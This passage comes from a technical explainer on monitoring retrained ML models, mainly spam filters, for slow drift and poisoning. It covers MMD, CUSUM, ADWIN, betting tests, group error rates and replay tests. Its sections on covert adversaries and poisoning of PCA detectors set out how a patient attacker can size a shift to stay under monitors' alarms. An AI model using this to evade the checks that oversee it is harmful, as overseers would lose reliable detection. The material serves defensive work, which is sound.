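where E stands for the average. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a case is on average as similar to cases in the other set as to those in its own, and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only then.

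In the invoice example, let k be 1 when two messages match on both features and 0 otherwise. Two reference messages match with probability 0.25, two current messages with probability 0.5, and a reference message and a current message with probability 0.25. MMD² is then 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, which shows the change clearly.

Real samples always differ a little, so operators usually check an MMD value with a permutation test. They pool the two samples, split them at random many times and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original. Because MMD is a single number for the whole distribution, it doesn't show what changed.

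The attack on the toy filter changes only the labels, so no input monitor could detect it. Input monitoring is more useful against attacks that have to add unusual material, such as spam full of words from legitimate mail. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends watching the training data for shifts in its distribution as an early warning of tampering. For this to catch skew through feedback, the monitored data has to include the labels.

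### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before labels arrive, several methods can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest one, in which the estimated accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to its chosen answers. If the filter gives its decisions an average probability of 95%, the estimated error rate is 5%.

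The same idea gives separate estimates for each kind of error. Let p be the calibrated probability that a message is spam, and suppose the filter blocks messages with p at or above a threshold t. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas used in NannyML, an open-source monitoring library:

expected false positives = Σ (1 − p) over messages with p ≥ t

expected false negatives = Σ p over messages with p < t

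For example, if the filter blocks 1,000 messages with an average spam probability of 97%, about 30 of them should be legitimate.

These estimates depend on calibration, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy is to adjust the probabilities until the estimated accuracy matches the real accuracy on labelled validation data. Li and colleagues note that using the same adjustment for all classes can make the estimates inaccurate when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on six tasks, it reduced the estimation error in real-world classification by 43% compared with earlier methods. The tests mainly covered changes in how images were acquired, such as a different scanner, so they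 provide little evidence about other kinds of drift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates the error rate from a confidence threshold instead of an average. Suppose a filter makes errors on 5% of validation messages. The operator finds the confidence level that 5% of those messages fall below, say 70%. If 8% of next month's messages fall below 70%, the estimated error rate is 8%. The probabilities don't have to be exactly right, but the share of messages below the threshold must still match the error rate on new data. On image and text benchmarks with many kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

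Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that common measures of how far the inputs have shifted, including MMD, do not reliably predict a model's accuracy. The change in the model's average confidence was a better predictor across a range of shifts and models.

All these methods need an assumption about how inputs relate to correct labels. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine the new P(y|x). Either of two common assumptions is enough for this. One is that P(y|x) has not changed and the new inputs are all of kinds that appeared before. The other is that P(x|y) has not changed and only the class proportions have. Which assumption is true can matter a lot, but the inputs alone cannot show it.

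The same change in inputs can accompany either a fall or a rise in the error rate. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message about parcels and delivers everything else. Half of all mail is spam, and parcels are the subject of 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, so the filter's error rate is 35%. Now the share of mail about parcels rises from 25% to 30%. If this is because people are ordering more parcels and P(y|x) is unchanged, the error rate falls to 34%. If it is because spam has grown to two thirds of all mail and P(x|y) is unchanged, the error rate rises to 43%.

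Confidence-based estimates can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. For example, messages linking to the hijacked file-sharing site may look exactly as they did before. The model then gives them the same probabilities, so the estimated error rate doesn't change while the real one rises.

Poisoned labels cause a different failure, because they corrupt the model's confidence. The last column of the toy filter's table is calculated on the assumption that the filter's probabilities match the training labels, including the false ones. In the fifth cycle the estimated error rate falls from 29.2% to 28.3%, while the true rate jumps from 30.5% to 36.1%. The operator could repair the estimate here by recalibrating each new version on freshly verified labels, but the estimate would then depend on those labels, and it would still fail if concept drift began after the recalibration. Kopanitsa's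 results are another reason for caution, since calibration was often the first thing to deteriorate.

### Error rates by group

As the Welsh messages showed, an overall error rate can hide a large change in a small group. The same is true of false positives. Suppose 5% of a filter's legitimate mail comes from one group of senders, and the filter wrongly blocks 4% of legitimate mail from every group. After a retraining, the false positive rate for this group triples to 12% and stays at 4% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes

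0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.4%

This is only 0.4 points higher than before. By the sample-size formula given earlier, with NIST's correction, the operator would need about 19,600 verified legitimate messages to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall change, but only about 80 from the affected group if it were tested separately. Measuring the group's own error rate is therefore a far more efficient way to detect this kind of skew, provided that the operator thinks to do it.

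Each group's rate needs a confidence interval, because rates from small samples vary more by chance. The figures below are 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for rare events.

| Legitimate messages checked from the group | Interval when 4% are blocked | Interval when 12% are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 10.1% to 14.2% |

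A random sample of 1,000 legitimate messages would include about 50 from this group, too few to keep the two intervals from overlapping. An operator who monitors many groups also has to expect false alarms. If nothing has changed and each of 20 independent groups has a 5% chance of crossing its limit, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

Operators usually compare a model's performance across groups for reasons of fairness, and call this bias monitoring. *TRIAGE*, which proposes a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable averages can hide drift within vulnerable populations. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, lists subgroup performance and false positive and false negative rates among the indicators that hospitals should define in advance. These measurements are also useful for security, because an attacker often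 wants to change the model's behaviour for only one group, such as a competitor's newsletters. AWS advises operators to compare each new model with earlier versions and look for losses in specific areas.

False negative rates should also be measured by group. A spammer who wants pill advertisements delivered may raise the false negative rate for those messages without changing any other rate, so the groups should include types of content as well as types of people. Even then, group monitoring can only detect harm within defined categories, and an attacker may target a combination that nobody has defined.

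### How often the measurements agree

The best evidence comes from medicine, where several studies have applied more than one kind of monitoring to the same model. They mostly cover fixed models on changing data, a simpler case than a model that changes with every retraining.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tracked the AUC of a model that detects 14 findings in chest X-rays, and ran MMD tests on the images and the model's outputs. The data were 239,235 X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, radiologists could easily see that the X-rays had changed. The combined MMD test detected the change after a delay, but the average AUC stayed roughly the same.

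This doesn't prove that performance monitoring failed, since the model may have continued to work. But there are two reasons to be careful with the stable AUC. First, it was an average over many findings. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. Second, the labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and drift can affect such a program too.

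Input monitoring can also reveal that a labelled sample no longer represents the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. If the model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, the measured accuracy is 89%. If the patient mix reverses and the hospital still checks 90 men and 10 women, it still measures 89%, although true accuracy has fallen to 81%.

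The MMD tests also had weaknesses. With 500 images in each sample, the combined test failed to detect even a large artificial increase in the share of men. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital could need months to collect, it detected the change once men made up an extra 40% of the sample. Sensitivity also varied by group, and the researchers could not explain why. With 4,000 images, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over.

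Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. They applied MMD to the model's outputs, without labels. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave, that averaging over the longer period had hidden.

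They also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests. After one of these changes, the model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. In this case, an output monitor with no access to labels did point to real harm, and the group figures showed which patients were affected. But an upgrade to a different blood test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift.

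Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the disagreement between inputs and outputs more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and lower resolution, and gave them to two public classifiers. One monitor applied MMD to each classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before making its predictions. The other applied MMD to the raw scores behind the predictions. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised alarms in 3% to 7% of tests.

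The more sensitive monitor was not necessarily more useful. A classifier's last layer ignores some directions in the representation, so the researchers could change the representation along those directions without affecting any prediction. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor in none. With two other classifiers, the researchers shifted the outputs directly, by up to one unit. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, but the representation monitor detected none.

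Badea and colleagues then checked which signals predicted a loss of performance. The average movement in the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of increases in the Brier score, the mean squared error of those probabilities. The representation monitor was a better predictor of losses in AUC. The alterations were artificial, and the two original classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The other two classifiers scored about 0.77 and showed the same difference between the monitors. An alarm on the representation is therefore a good reason to check the scanner or the data pipeline, but an operator needs labels, or at least a change in the outputs, before concluding that the model has become worse.

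## Setting alarms for slow change, and the limits of any alarm

An operator who has chosen what to measure still has to decide how much change should raise an alarm. An alarm's performance is described by its false-alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, the average time from the start of a change to the alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. Slow skew makes this trade-off difficult because each month's change may be no larger than ordinary fluctuation.

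### Choosing the reference window

A monitor compares current data with a stretch of past data called the reference window. Suppose a filter delivers half of all mail and blocks the rest, and the delivered share then rises by five percentage points a month until it reaches 75%. The table shows the population stability index (PSI), the measure of change in outputs described earlier, for three choices of reference window.

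| Month | Delivered/blocked | PSI against the previous month | PSI against all earlier months | PSI against the original month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55/45 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 60/40 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 65/35 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 70/30 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 75/25 | 0.013 | 0.104 | 0.275 |

When each month is compared with the one before, the PSI never passes 0.013 and so stays below the warning level of 0.1, as it did for the toy filter. When each month is compared with the original month, the PSI passes that level in the fourth month and reaches about 0.27 in the fifth. PSI grows roughly with the square of a change, so spreading a shift evenly over five months makes each monthly value about one twenty-fifth of the value for the whole shift.

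Comparing each month with all earlier months works better than comparing it with the previous month alone, but the alarm still comes late because the skewed months become part of the reference. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes the same problem in statistical tests that rank each new observation among all those collected so far. Once enough observations have been collected after the shift, later ones look typical and the evidence of a shift weakens.

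To catch gradual skew, an operator needs at least one fixed reference taken from a period with verified labels. If the skew had already begun in that period, the monitor will treat it as normal.

A fixed reference also raises more false alarms, because legitimate changes accumulate too. If a filter delivers 75% of mail because its operator has signed up a bank that sends millions of statements, the comparison with the original month gives the same PSI of 0.27, and will do so every month from then on. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a sliding window of their scores with a frozen reference. On mixed production traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times the intended rate unless the thresholds had been recalibrated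 on representative traffic.

It is safer to renew the reference only after someone has used fresh verified labels to explain the change, because renewing it automatically brings back the original problem in larger steps. It is also safer to keep the old reference, as with old editions of the golden set.

Reweighting can also handle some honest change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one monitor for the inputs and another for inputs and labels together. When the first detects a change in the inputs, the second gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new mix. In the paper's example of a model that predicts sepsis, the reweighted monitor raises no alarm if a hospital's patients become somewhat younger, because the reference data already include many young patients. It does raise an alarm if patients become much older than any in the reference data, or if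 a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children. Using this method for a spam filter requires verified labels.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Even with a fixed reference, judging each day or month separately wastes evidence. Ten slightly bad days in a row mean more than one of them alone. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure from 1954 that adds the deviations up:

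Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum starts at zero, and at each step the operator adds xₜ − μ₀ − k to it. If the sum falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero so that a long good period cannot hide a later bad one. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose specialists label 400 random messages a day, the filter's normal error rate is 5%, and the operator sets k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in percentage points. An invented run of nine days might look like this:

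| Day | Error rate | Error rate minus 5.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.50% | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.00% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5.25% | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 7.00% | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 6.25% | 0.75 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 5.75% | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 7.00% | 1.50 | 5.25 (alarm) |

The run as a whole is unusual, even though no single day in it is. A normal filter also has an error rate of 7% or more on about one day in twenty.

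The allowance k determines which changes accumulate. If the error rate rises by more than k, the sum tends to climb. If it rises by less, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm needs a run of bad luck on top of the change. A standard approximation, which treats the daily error rates as normally distributed with a constant spread, gives these averages:

| Lasting rise in the error rate | Average time to an alarm |
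|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 450 days |
| 0.1 points | 230 days |
| 0.3 points | 77 days |
| 0.5 points | 33 days |
| 1 point | 10 days |
| 2 points | 4 days |

A rule that tested each day separately, with the same false-alarm interval, would take about a month to detect a one-point rise.

CUSUM works best for a given rise when k is half that rise. With k = 0.15 and h raised to about 10.8 to keep the false-alarm interval at 450 days, the delay for a 0.3-point rise falls from 77 days to 55. The delay for a one-point rise grows only from 10 days to 13, so an operator worried about slow skew should choose a small k or run two CUSUMs with different values of k.

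If skew adds half a point of error in each monthly retraining cycle, the original settings would usually produce an alarm before the end of the second month. This requires about 12,000 expert labels a month and a μ₀ that stays at 5%. An operator who re-estimates μ₀ after each retraining is only comparing each month with the one before.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts its reference automatically. It keeps a window of recent results, such as whether each prediction was right, and splits it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. It sets this threshold using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the true average. Lowering a setting called δ raises the threshold and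 gives fewer false alarms.

Choosing ADWIN's δ takes trial and error. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tried five values on simulated streams with a known change, using a window of 500 observations. During calibration, δ = 0.002 produced no false alarms before the change, while at δ = 0.001 ADWIN sometimes missed an abrupt change completely. Settings that rarely raised alarms on one random stream could raise them often on another. In 51 of 54 calibration runs on a dataset of transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, ADWIN used up all its allowed retrainings on false alarms before the change.

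Dasari also found that ADWIN missed gradual drift, and a short calculation shows why. For two halves of 250 observations each, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.002 requires the error rates to differ by about 17 percentage points, even before any correction for trying many splits. A slow skew changes the error rate far less than that within 500 messages. Longer windows lower this threshold, but ADWIN discards the older data after each alarm, so it can no longer compare new behaviour with the original.

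### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single check of the data. Monitoring repeats the test, so false alarms add up over time just as they do across many groups. Testing a new, independent batch every day at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed the same effect when data accumulate. They simulated yes-or-no results with a true rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong 10% of the time when they computed it once at a fixed sample size, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

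Splitting the permitted error among the tests restores the guarantee but makes each test less sensitive. If the first test gets half of a 5% allowance, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets only about 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the resulting confidence intervals did not narrow as more data came in. Allowances that shrink more slowly worked better, but still gave wider intervals than a method designed for continuous checking.

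Such methods often rest on an imaginary bet. Prinster and colleagues explain the version known as a conformal test martingale. The operator first gives every case a score for how unusual it is, and then computes for each new case the share p of scores at least as unusual as its own. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each p before it appears, and each bet multiplies the money by

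1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 to bet on small values, 1 to bet on large ones, and 0 to sit out. While nothing changes, p averages 0.5 and no strategy can make money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. An alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often the operator checks. If a shift makes new cases more unusual, so that p averages 0.3, betting on small values multiplies the money by 1.2 on average, and it would pass 20 units after roughly 20 cases.

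In the standard version, new cases join the pool used to compute p, which causes the contamination described earlier. A newer version compares every case with a fixed reference set, and charges a small fee on each bet because the reference set is only a sample. Because of this fee, a gambler who keeps betting through a long quiet period loses money, and has to win it back after the shift before any alarm can sound.

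Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time. Whenever the shift comes, one of them has just started betting and has lost nothing. In simulations with an abrupt shift of one standard deviation, the older fixed-reference method took a median of 24 observations to detect a shift at the start, but 216 when 4,000 normal observations came first. The new method's delay grew by two to four observations each time the normal period before the shift became about 2.7 times as long. On photographs that suddenly became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new method needed 51 images to detect the change, while the older method needed 245.

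CUSUM fixes the average time between false alarms, so a false alarm is certain to come eventually, but its worst-case detection delay does not depend on when the change begins. The betting tests instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens, which makes them slower to detect changes that begin later. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay of any test with this guarantee grows at least with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period before the change. Occasional false alarms are usually acceptable for a filter that will run for years. An operator can also convert the betting tests' guarantee into CUSUM's kind by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that if each test has at most a chance δ of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm for the combination is at least 1/δ steps.

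There is less evidence on slow change. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that the data switch to a new distribution and stay there. They also tested gradual drift, but their slowest drift moved the average by 1.5 standard deviations per 100 observations, much faster than a skew spread over months of mail.

### Alarms for harmful change only

The tests so far react to any change in what they measure. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an operator should usually ignore changes that don't make the model worse, and they test the model's risk directly. Risk here means the average of some measure of loss, such as the error rate. Their null hypothesis is

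risk in use ≤ original risk + tolerance

The operator uses a labelled sample to compute an upper confidence bound for the model's original risk, then keeps updating a lower confidence bound for its risk in deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The reference is fixed, and the guarantee holds even if the data drift continuously.

The image experiments included both harmless and harmful changes. A network trained to read handwritten digits handled some visible distortions but failed when the digits were moved within the image, a change a person would barely notice. Of three strengths of fog added to photographs, only the strongest was consistently harmful.

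When the data keep drifting, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, which responds slowly to harm that starts late. Suppose a filter has an error rate of 5% for a year and then 15%, and the tolerance is a rise of five percentage points. The average takes another year to reach the 10% limit. Restarting the test regularly avoids this delay, as long as the original risk remains the reference. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead applies the betting approach to the model's current risk.

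Labels are the other constraint. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated risk = A + (B − C)

where A is the average loss on unlabelled cases according to the synthetic labels, B is the average loss on the labelled cases according to the true labels, and C is the average loss on those same labelled cases according to the synthetic labels. The difference B − C corrects for errors in the synthetic labels, so the estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is poor. A better labelling model makes it more precise.

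Zhang and colleagues simulated a gradual decline by slowly adding noise to the images given to a classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began receiving questions it could not answer. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Synthetic labels helped only a little. The delays were long even with a permitted total false-alarm probability of 25%, and would have been longer with a lower one.

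According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the less a shift increases the risk, the longer a test of this kind takes to detect it. An attacker can therefore delay detection by keeping the increase small.

### Setting the false-alarm interval for many metrics

Operators who follow the advice to measure errors by group may end up with dozens of monitors. If 20 independent monitors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 days, the operator will get one every 50 days. It makes sense to set each monitor's false-alarm rate by working backwards from the number of alarms the staff can properly investigate. For 20 monitors to give one false alarm a year in total, each must average about 20 years between false alarms.

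CUSUM's detection delay grows slowly as the average interval between false alarms lengthens. In the example with 400 labels a day, lengthening that interval from 450 days to 20 years means raising the alarm threshold h from 5 to about 8.3. This increases the average delay in detecting a one-point rise from 10 days to 17.

For tests with a fixed false-alarm probability, Leong describes two standard corrections. To keep the total false-alarm probability at α across m tests, the Bonferroni correction sets each test's level at α/m, and the Šidák correction sets it at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). With 20 tests and a total of 5%, these levels are 0.250% and 0.256%. There is little reason to prefer the Šidák correction, because it assumes that the tests are independent, and different measures of the same mail are not. An operator could also give a larger share of the total to the error rate on verified labels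 than to a count of links per message.

Threshold formulas assume well-behaved data, so calibrating on real records is better. Leong ran the whole monitor on 50 streams with no shift, took the highest value of the statistic from each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This controls false alarms only over a period as long as the test streams, and only if live traffic resembles them. The records should also include ordinary disturbances such as weekends and holidays. If they include an undetected skew, the threshold will be too high to catch it.

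### Changes that window comparisons miss

A monitor will miss some changes even with unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues studied detectors that compare the data in two windows, and proved exactly which changes each common arrangement misses. If both windows slide forward together, the detector misses regular cycles whose length matches the window. With a fixed reference window, it misses such cycles only if their average also matches the reference. With a growing reference window, it misses only changes that occur entirely within the initial window. A detector that updates in chunks can also miss changes within a chunk. Changing the statistic doesn't help in these cases, because the averages over the two windows are identical.

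Experiments on artificial data, with 500 runs for each combination, matched these predictions with one exception. Hinder and colleagues add that the undetected patterns may be numerically unstable, so a real attacker could struggle to maintain them.

Combining detectors helps because a change goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. Two monitors with the same window length share most of their blind spots, while one with a fixed reference and one with a sliding reference of a different length share few. A detector that looks for any change inside a single window is another option, and it does not have these blind spots.

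The result also has a defensive use. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by monitoring pressure, which follows daily and weekly cycles of demand. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends. With one-week windows, the weekly cycle fell into the blind spot and the detector mainly flagged the leak. A mail operator can use one-week windows to avoid an alarm every Saturday.

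With enough data, any of the three arrangements would eventually reveal a steady skew in one direction, even the growing reference that reacted so late in the PSI example. But real samples are noisy, so a small enough change takes a very long time to detect.

### How much harm a patient attacker can do

Two papers calculate how long. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, consider an attacker who knows the monitor's false-alarm interval γ and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. They analyse CUSUM because it is the best possible rule by a standard criterion: among all rules with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, it has the shortest worst-case average delay. For a shift of μ standard deviations and a threshold h, their formulas are

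γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

In these formulas, h applies to a rescaled sum that measures the strength of the evidence, so its values differ from those in the error-rate example. The operator solves the first equation for h and puts the result into the second. For γ = 10,000 samples:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Average delay (samples) | Accumulated harm (shift × delay) |
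|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |

The attacker does most harm with a shift of about 0.03, because a larger shift triggers the alarm too soon and a smaller one does too little damage per sample. With a shift of 0.01, the alarm takes 5,640 samples on average, compared with 10,000 when nothing has changed. An alarm is therefore only weak evidence of an attack this small, since alarms are more than half as frequent without one.

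For a fixed shift, the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the delay for a shift of one standard deviation only from 15 samples to 24. But an attacker who knows about the new setting can reduce the shift in response. If the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, here from 0.01 to 0.001 standard deviations, the delay rises from 5,640 samples to about 564,000. The delay is still the same fraction of the false-alarm interval, but the accumulated harm is ten times as large. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the most harm an attacker can do before detection grows in proportion to √γ. In the formulas above, the maximum is about 0.77√γ.

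If 5% of a filter's decisions are wrong, the standard deviation for a single message is about 22 percentage points. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 7.2%, and the operator needs about 605 verified labels to detect it. The filter would make about 13 extra errors on those 605 messages. If the operator labels one message in a thousand, the filter would make about 13,000 extra errors across all the mail it handles while the operator collects those labels.

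Because of the square root, the operator has to accept four times as many false alarms or label four times as many messages a day to halve the maximum harm.

The 2025 results treat the measurements as a continuous random process, Brownian motion with a drift that starts at an unknown time. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends them to observations made at discrete times, and shows that the same formulas hold in the limit as γ grows and the shift shrinks. It verifies the conditions for this when the data follow a normal or an exponential distribution. Both papers assume that the observations are independent, that the shift stays constant once it begins, and that the detector is given the distributions before and after the change.

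The last assumption favours the defender. Real operators don't know the size of the shift in advance, and their data have trends and cycles, so they should expect longer delays. It is less clear whom the other assumptions favour. An attacker may have to increase the shift over time to achieve anything, which makes detection easier. The harm may also not be proportional to the shift. In the toy example, the first small movements of the boundary barely changed the overall error rate but let more spam through. If harm grows more than proportionally with the shift, very small shifts become less attractive to an attacker, and the maximum harm grows more slowly than √γ.

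The result is best read as a limit on what an operator can expect from monitoring. For a given supply of labels and tolerance for false alarms, no alarm rule is guaranteed to catch every slow shift before it does noticeable damage. Attackers may not be able to reach this limit in practice, because that takes precise control over a model they influence only through its training data.

### Replaying known shifts

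Because real delays depend on details that no formula covers, an operator should measure them. One way is to replay known slow shifts on a copy of the system, kept separate from live users and live training data. The test goes through these steps:

1. Take several months of archived data with verified labels, and keep them apart from the data used to set the thresholds.
2. Choose a starting point and add a known change from there on, such as wrong labels on an extra 2% of spam in each retraining cycle.
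3. Run the copy through its normal cycles, retraining included, with the monitors switched on.
4. Record when the first alarm sounds and how many extra errors the model has made by then.
5. Run the same data again without the change.
6. Repeat with different samples, starting points and speeds.

Any test of the monitor has to retrain the model, because the model can shift a little in every retraining cycle. Feeding altered messages to a frozen model only shows how the monitor responds to drift in its inputs.

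The unaltered run in step 5 prevents lucky false alarms from counting as detections. Leong's experiments used such pairs for 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, window length and random sample. The monitor raised an alarm after the shift began in 91.5% of the runs. The figure falls to 86.8% if an alarm counts only when the matching stream without a shift raised none. Leong points out that the shifts were mostly from harmless to harmful requests, which changes the scores a lot, so these rates are little evidence of how well the monitor detects slow skew.

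If the operator averages the delay over successful detections only, a monitor that misses all the difficult cases can look fast. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a miss as an infinite delay and reporting the median. Leaving out misses can change results substantially. In Leong's data, the pairing of classifier and shift seemed to explain about 19% of the variation in delay when the analysis left out runs with no detection, but only 2% to 3% when it allowed for them.

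The number of replays limits how precisely the operator can estimate a monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 replayed shifts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 83% to 94%. Running 100 replays at each of several speeds takes a lot of retraining for a large model, but an operator can do it overnight for a spam filter.

The most useful result of these tests is a curve showing, for each speed of skew, how often the monitor catches it and how much harm occurs before detection. If the filter's monitors reliably catch half a point of extra error per cycle but miss a tenth of a point, the operator knows that the other defences have to stop the slower attacks. The curve would also help an attacker, because the covert strategy depends on knowing the monitor's settings. The operator should therefore restrict access to the curve as carefully as to the golden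 set.

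## Experiments on slow, deliberate poisoning of retrained models

Since 2008, researchers have tested slow, deliberate poisoning on a few systems. Most of these experiments were on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data don't fit. Operators retrain these detectors as normal data change, so an attacker can try to poison the new training data, as with a spam filter.

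### A network detector retrained every week

The best-known experiments used traffic records from Abilene, a research network that linked 12 hubs across the United States. They tested a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic. The traffic from one hub to another is called a flow, and there were 144 flows. Every five minutes the detector received the total volume on each of 54 links, but not the volume of each flow.

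The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day, so a few directions describe nearly all normal variation. The detector used four directions, measured how far each new set of link volumes lay from the closest combination of them, and raised an alarm if the distance passed a threshold.

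An example with two links and invented numbers shows how poisoning can make such a detector less sensitive. Suppose traffic on both links follows the same daily cycle, with a variance of 100, and each link has its own noise, with a variance of 1. PCA finds one main direction, the diagonal along which both volumes rise equally. A flood that adds 10 units to the second link alone lies 7.1 units from the diagonal. Erratic junk traffic on the second link during training turns the main direction towards that link, so the same flood looks less unusual.

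| Variance of the junk traffic | Angle of the main direction | Distance of the flood from "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 7.1 |
| 100 | 58° | 5.3 |
| 300 | 73° | 2.9 |

With an alarm threshold of 5, the detector would catch the flood in the first two cases and miss it in the third.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest account of the real experiments. Nelson trained the detector on one week of traffic and tested it on the next week by adding a simulated flood to each flow in every five-minute interval. In each experiment the attacker poisoned a single flow, and the results are averages over all 144 flows. The table shows the results when all the poisoning took place within one training week.

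| What the attacker could observe | Extra traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.67% |
| One link | 10% | 28% |
| The whole network | 10% | 38% |
| The whole network | 30% | about 90% |

The attacker who could observe the whole network is mainly a worst case, since few outsiders could do so. Nelson also considers an increase of 30% risky for the attacker, because an operator would probably notice it. The 3.67% baseline favours the detector, because Nelson chose the two weeks of data on which it missed the fewest floods.

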